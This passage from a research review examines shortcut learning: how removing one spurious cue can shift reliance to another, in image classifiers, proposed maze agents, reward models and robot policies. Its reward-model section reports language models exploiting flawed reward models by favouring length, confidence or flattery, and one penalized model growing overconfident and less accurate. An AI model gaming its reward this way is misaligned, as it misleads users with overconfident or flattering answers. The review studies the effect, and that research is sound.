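Alavi turned this test into a training procedure called PEEL, which stands for Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn. It starts with an ordinary trained network and a list of candidate edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark. It applies each edit to images the network has not trained on and measures the average change in the score. If an edit changes the score more than harmless edits such as mirroring the image, it goes on to an audit, which checks 50 examples of the edit and discards it if it alters the core feature too often. PEEL then retrains the network with the surviving edits and repeats the process until no candidate has a significant effect.

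PEEL can cover several cues in the same round. On the cat-and-dog pictures, where it ranked the shortcuts almost exactly by salience, worst-group accuracy reached 71.3%, about the same as when Alavi chose all four shortcuts by hand. On UrbanCars, PEEL raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1% and left every gap at about 2 points or less.

A designer still has to supply the list of candidates, but a variant called MD-PEEL generates its own by comparing images that the network gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with those it classifies confidently. One AI model describes the images, and another turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "forest backgrounds are more common in this group". The procedure then tests each hypothesis by editing images. Alavi made these edits either exactly, by reassembling the picture from its parts, or with an image-generating model.

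| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | With exact edits | With generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermarks | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the shortcut) | 44.8% | – | 42.8% |
| Spawrious (dog breeds), easier version | 55.1% | – | 73.2% |
| Spawrious, harder version | 34.1% | – | 46.5% |

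The exact edits came from the same operations that had created the datasets, so MD-PEEL only had to pick the right ones. The generated edits are a more realistic test. Their main weakness was that they often had no useful effect. On the two bird datasets and UrbanCars, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true type of background, and no editor could reliably add or remove a watermark.

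In one run on the bird photographs, the first round found only the background. The second round, after retraining, found the watermark, and covering it raised accuracy on the worst group from 93.5% to 98.1%. The original networks had already relied on the watermark, so the second round probably exposed an existing cue, although the result looks like proxy substitution.

A repeated search like this also needs good controls. MD-PEEL tests its edits on images where the network is unusually confident or unusually unsure, and almost any large edit moves the score on such images. The original test therefore wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one water scene with another, and 9 of 28 cues that training had already covered. After seeing the results, Alavi added a placebo of the same kind as a control. Both numbers fell to zero, while all the genuine findings from the first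 round were still confirmed. An experimenter who recolours an object to test an agent could also include a recolouring that should not matter, such as a slightly different shade of yellow.

Searching for shortcuts is not always worthwhile. In a test on pairs of sentences, Alavi randomized all 12 available kinds of rewriting without first checking which ones mattered. Accuracy on a difficult test set rose from 59.0% to 64.7%, a slightly larger gain than with the edits that PEEL or MD-PEEL selected.

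### Edits that damage the core feature

In the bird experiment, Alavi simulated faulty edits by pasting in a bird of the other type and keeping the old label. With the background covered and the watermark uncovered, replacing the bird in 5% of the edited images lowered the worst group's accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The network learned from these images that the bird sometimes didn't match the label, while the watermark still usually did.

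Covering both shortcuts made the network more tolerant of faulty edits, because no easy cue remained for it to use instead of the bird. But once at least 20% of the edits were faulty, it predicted the more common type of bird. Alavi's theory had predicted limits of 10% with only the background covered and 50% with both cues covered, which was too optimistic. After seeing the results, Alavi corrected the theory for the unequal numbers of the two bird types, which gave limits of 3% and 21%.

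Edits often go wrong this way. One image editor altered the object in at least 75% of its attempts on the bird and car pictures, and an automatic checker accepted many of these edits. Depending on the dataset, 38.5% to 81.4% of the accepted edits had an altered object. Alavi solved this by preventing the editor from painting over the object. Without the audit, PEEL's worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs was 85.6% instead of 98.2%.

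Alavi also tried a network that learned to generate its own edits. It often painted over the object, and the image model used to check the edits accepted 79% to 92% of the damaging ones. The resulting classifiers did not outperform those from standard training by more than chance variation.

### Reducing several shortcuts without naming them

In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that needs no list of shortcuts. They first trained image networks on five versions of the same dataset, with backgrounds, watermarks, both or neither. On altered test images, networks trained with informative backgrounds did worst, those trained with informative watermarks did better, and those trained with both fell in between. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the networks relied partly on the watermark instead of the background, so removing a weak shortcut could increase reliance on a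 strong one.

This is closer to evidence of increased reliance than the UrbanCars gaps are, because adding a cue improved performance when another cue misled the network. But Zhao and colleagues call the pattern an assumption that often holds, and they did not separately measure how much each cue changed the score.

The method trains two copies of a network, one after the other. The first receives an extra penalty for confident mistakes, because networks that rely on shortcuts are often overconfident. The second learns from both the correct labels and the first copy's answers. Random parts of each image are also hidden from its attention, so that it cannot always rely on the same region. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points on images with a misleading background, 6.8 points on those with a misleading watermark and 4.5 points on those with both, to between 78.7% and 80.4%. Accuracy on ordinary images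 barely changed.

The gains don't show that the network switched to the core feature, since better use of any remaining cue could also raise accuracy. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out more generally that tests for known shortcuts don't establish whether a network uses meaningful features, and that removing these shortcuts can lead it to rely on unknown ones.

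The Whac-A-Mole effect was also barely visible in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. Nine other methods, including CutMix and JTT, stayed within 0.6 points of standard training on these images. The networks were larger than those in the UrbanCars tests and had already trained on a large image collection, and the watermarks varied in size and position. Any of these differences could have weakened the effect.

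### From pictures to mazes

A similar experiment with agents would be feasible. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained an agent in a small maze in 40 minutes. At that rate, training 80 agents, to match the 80 networks in Alavi's main experiment, would take about 53 hours on one graphics processor. An experimenter could train agents with every subset of position, colour, shape and size randomized, then test each agent on every combination.

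The design would need some changes to work in a maze, though. A misleading shortcut in Alavi's pictures always points to a wrong answer, but following yellow in a maze can lead an agent to the wrong object only if the maze contains an unrewarded yellow object, like Brown and Young's distractors. An agent also learns only from the objects it visits, so an experimenter would have to record which objects each agent reached as well as which levels it received.

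Agents also make many decisions in a row. If colour misleads an agent at 5% of forks, the agent will get through ten forks without a mistake only about 60% of the time. But a maze often lets the agent turn back, so a mistake may only add a few steps instead of losing it the whole reward. A small effect on one decision can have a large or negligible effect on the outcome, depending on the maze. The margin rule describes one decision at a time, but each move changes which cues the agent sees next.

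Prior learning also matters. On the bird photographs, covering the shortcuts and retraining only the final layer raised accuracy on the worst group to 95.7%, because the network had already learned to recognize objects from ImageNet. The same procedure worked poorly with the cat-and-dog networks, which had learned little about the animals. The maze agents also learned from scratch, so they may resemble the cat-and-dog networks. If an agent has followed only position and colour, it may lack a useful representation of shape when training randomizes both.

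## Evidence from robot policies and reward models

Few researchers have removed one cue from a larger system and measured another before and after. In the closest case, *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized a language model for writing long answers and then measured its confidence, accuracy and flattery.

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores the language model's answers. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and it may learn to score long, confident or flattering answers higher regardless of their quality. This reward is flawed, unlike the mouse's, but we can still ask what the learner follows once length no longer raises the score.

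### One length penalty in full

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on the reward

(reward model's score) − λ × (number of tokens) / 100,

where tokens are words or pieces of words. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and did four training runs at each value. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, stayed fixed throughout.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
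|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence in trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Share of correct answers dropped when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

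With λ at 8, the model wrote shorter answers, expressed more confidence and got more trivia questions wrong, all by statistically significant amounts. Flattery, measured in the last row, did not change significantly. Training without the penalty barely changed confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to exploit length had moved to confidence.

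However, the model's confidence rose only slightly. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, and by our arithmetic 15 of those 19 points came from lost accuracy. The size of that loss is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the final accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

The stronger penalty, with λ at 8, probably favored short answers rather than just neutralizing length. Answers became much shorter than the original model's, which is more like always putting the cheese far from the corner than like randomizing its position. With λ at 4, answers were about as long as before training, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or within the margin of error. Lamparth and colleagues suspect that four runs were too few to detect these changes.

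Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether reliance on confidence had increased, and they used only one reward model, one language model and one set of training prompts.

### How confidence can rise without extra weight

In this experiment, the reward's own weight on confidence could not have increased. The reward model was fixed, and the length penalty subtracts the same amount from a confident answer as from a hedged one of the same length.

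The language model's confidence can still change, because confidence and length are related in the answers it writes. Training balances the reward against a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the original model. Lamparth and colleagues work through a case in which the reward is a weighted sum of features that follow a joint normal distribution, each with a variance of 1. In that case, removing a weight a from length changes average confidence by

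−a × r / β,

where r is the correlation between length and confidence in the original model's answers. If a and β are both 1 and r is −0.5, confidence rises by half a standard deviation although its weight stays the same. A negative correlation is plausible here, since Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that models can write longer, more hedged answers when they are unsure.

If r is positive, removing the reward for length lowers confidence instead. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction as redirection, and the second unwanted feature falls in their constructed example of harmful substitution. Their term therefore covers cases where the learner does not turn to another proxy.

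The same formula applies to quality. If longer answers tend to be better, removing the reward for length lowers quality, regardless of how confidence changes. This could explain some of the lost trivia accuracy.

Such a correlation might also increase flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. After controlling for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour endorsement. The training experiment might not have detected this, because it measured whether the model abandons a correct answer under pressure, not whether it approves of bad behaviour.

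### Biases that were already there

The reward model in the length experiment already favoured confident answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested it along with four others. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were direct than when they began with an expression of doubt. Adding such an expression to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

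They also tested flattery, using only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. The model in the length experiment did so 31% of the time. These biases existed without any length penalty, so a test run only after a penalty might just detect biases that were already there. The two papers have the same lead authors, so they are not independent.

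Trying to remove a bias can also reverse it. Several newer reward models penalized long answers after their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. On school mathematics problems, these models scored the correct answer above a wrong one less often when the correct answer was wordy.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, applied two corrections for length to existing reward models. One subtracts a fixed amount per character, and the other estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate. For several cues, they compared accuracy before and after correction on pairs in which the better answer had less of the cue. The table gives the results for one reward model, FsfairX.

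| The better answer has | No correction | Fixed penalty | Estimated correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer characters | 77.9% | 85.1% | 86.0% |
| Fewer paragraphs | 75.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| Less word overlap with the question | 82.5% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Fewer exclamation marks | 71.1% | 77.3% | 78.4% |

Accuracy rose in all of the lower rows, but it should have fallen if suppressing length had made the other biases more harmful. The comparison is confounded, because an answer with fewer paragraphs is usually shorter too and would benefit directly from a length correction. Pairs matched for length would separate the two effects.

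Results for a second reward model, GRM, were mixed. The estimated correction caused the largest drop in accuracy, 3.2 points on answers with fewer paragraphs. But it also lowered accuracy on shorter answers by a point, so it may have strengthened the length bias instead of replacing it with another bias.

Shinoda and colleagues' own method finds the neurons in the reward model whose activity correlates most with each of five style features and fixes that activity at its median. Accuracy on answers with fewer paragraphs fell by about a point in both reward models, even though paragraphs were one of the five targets. The researchers suggest that the interventions for different biases may interact.

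None of these experiments retrained a reward model to see whether it learned more about the remaining cues, as gradient starvation would predict. An experimenter could train one reward model on ordinary preference data and another on data in which length no longer predicts people's choices. The experimenter could then add a hedge to an answer without changing its length, and compare how much each model's score changes to test whether the second model relies more on hedging.

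### When the test set changes the answer

Whether a correction seems to work can depend on which answers the experimenter compares. Lamparth and colleagues retested Huang and colleagues' 2025 estimated length correction on five reward models. Across answers to many different questions, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within sets of 64 answers to the same question, from which the reward model had to pick the best, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and most of the reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher.

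An experimenter who saw only the first result might blame any remaining errors on a new bias, although length was still influencing the choice. Tests that combine cues also make errors hard to attribute. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses one test made up of pairs in which the longer answer had at least as much formatting but people preferred the shorter one. A reward model that fails this test could be following length, formatting or both.

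Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers are not always enough to predict what a correction will do in training. They construct four cases that share a reward model, correction and test set, and differ only in the language model trained against the reward. The test scores are identical in all four cases, but the correction improves true quality in two and lowers it in the other two. In one case of each kind, another unwanted feature also changes. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter has to train the language model with and without the correction and measure the other features in its answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing such biases and found none that reported enough of these measurements to rule out substitution.

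### Robots that follow the camera angle

Most robot policies in this area learn by imitating recorded demonstrations and receive no reward. In an older problem with imitation learning, the cue comes from the policy's own past actions. A driver's next action usually resembles the previous one, so a policy that can infer the previous action from recent observations can predict the next one without using information about the road. It may, for example, keep braking because it was already braking.

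*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and introduces an adversarial training method against it. The method helped considerably on six standard control tasks, but the improvement was not significant when the policy worked from images, possibly because images contain many other traces of the previous action. The result alone does not establish that explanation.

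In newer systems, the policy receives camera images and a written instruction. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, further trained one such policy, π₀, on a real robot arm with two tasks. The demonstrations of the first task all came from one camera angle, and those of the second all came from another. When the robot received the second task's instruction with the camera at the first task's angle, it performed the first task. It had learned to follow the camera angle and ignore the instruction.

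They tried two remedies, and scored both the robot's success on unfamiliar pairings of angle and instruction and its tendency to follow the angle.

| Training data | Tendency to follow the angle | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one angle each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, shown from both angles | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial images of each task from the other angle | 0.15 | 55% |

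With the third object, the policy followed the instruction much more often, even though angle and task were still not fully separated. The first two tasks still appeared from only one angle each, so a policy could have fitted all the demonstrations by following the instruction for the third object and the angle otherwise. The robot showed no sign of using that rule.

This is evidence against the idea that a learner always turns to whatever shortcut the training data still permit. But Xing and colleagues did not measure reliance on a second misleading cue, such as the object's colour or the background, before and after they added the third object. They also say they did not investigate the order in which policies prefer different shortcuts.

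Their theory explains why variety alone may not be enough. Suppose the data have two equally large parts that share no camera angles and no tasks, and that angle and task are independent within each part. The camera angle then reveals which part a demonstration belongs to. This is always worth exactly one bit of information about the task. Xing and colleagues measure the correlation as

4 / (C + 4),

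where C is the total variety of angles and tasks within the two parts, in bits. If each part has one angle and one task, C is 0 and the correlation is 1. If each part has four equally common angles and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and the correlation falls to a third. The camera angle still provides the same one bit, which is now a smaller share of what varies. Overlap between the parts, which the third object created, reduces the information itself.

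In simulation, greater variety within each part weakened the shortcut, but only when camera angle and task varied independently. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of angles from 2 to 10 and gave each task its own angle, a smaller policy's success rate on unfamiliar pairings of angle and task fell to zero. This setup let the policy identify every task from the angle alone.

### Testing seven factors separately

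The simulated benchmark LIBERO-Plus tests which changes disrupt a robot policy. *DIVA* (2026) describes it as having 10,030 variants of standard tasks, each assigned to one of seven factors. Under the official rules, policies train only on the standard demonstrations, not on the variants.

The table gives success rates for four of the factors. The OpenVLA figures come from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), those for w²VLA from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), and those for ΔWAM from *ΔWAM* (2026).

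| Policy | Camera | Object layout | Background | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8% | 28.5% | 34.8% | 23.0% |
| w²VLA | 9.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 88.6% |
| ΔWAM | 60.9% | 58.4% | 94.1% | 91.2% |

The two policies from 2026 cope well with new backgrounds and wording but still have trouble with new camera positions and object layouts. This pattern shows which changes the policies are sensitive to, but it doesn't show substitution, because the policies differ in design and prior training, and there are no results comparing the same policy with and without training on one of the factors.

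Some of the scores are also ambiguous. A policy that ignores its instructions will do equally well when they are reworded, so success on reworded instructions does not prove that the policy uses them. The layout variants either move the target or add confusing objects. A policy could fail the first kind because it relies on position and the second because it relies on appearance.

An experimenter could still use the benchmark to test for substitution by training two copies of one policy, one with a fixed camera position and one with varied positions, and testing both on all seven factors. The layout tests would have to use a camera position unfamiliar to both copies, to rule out the loss of support from the camera view as an explanation for any difference between them.
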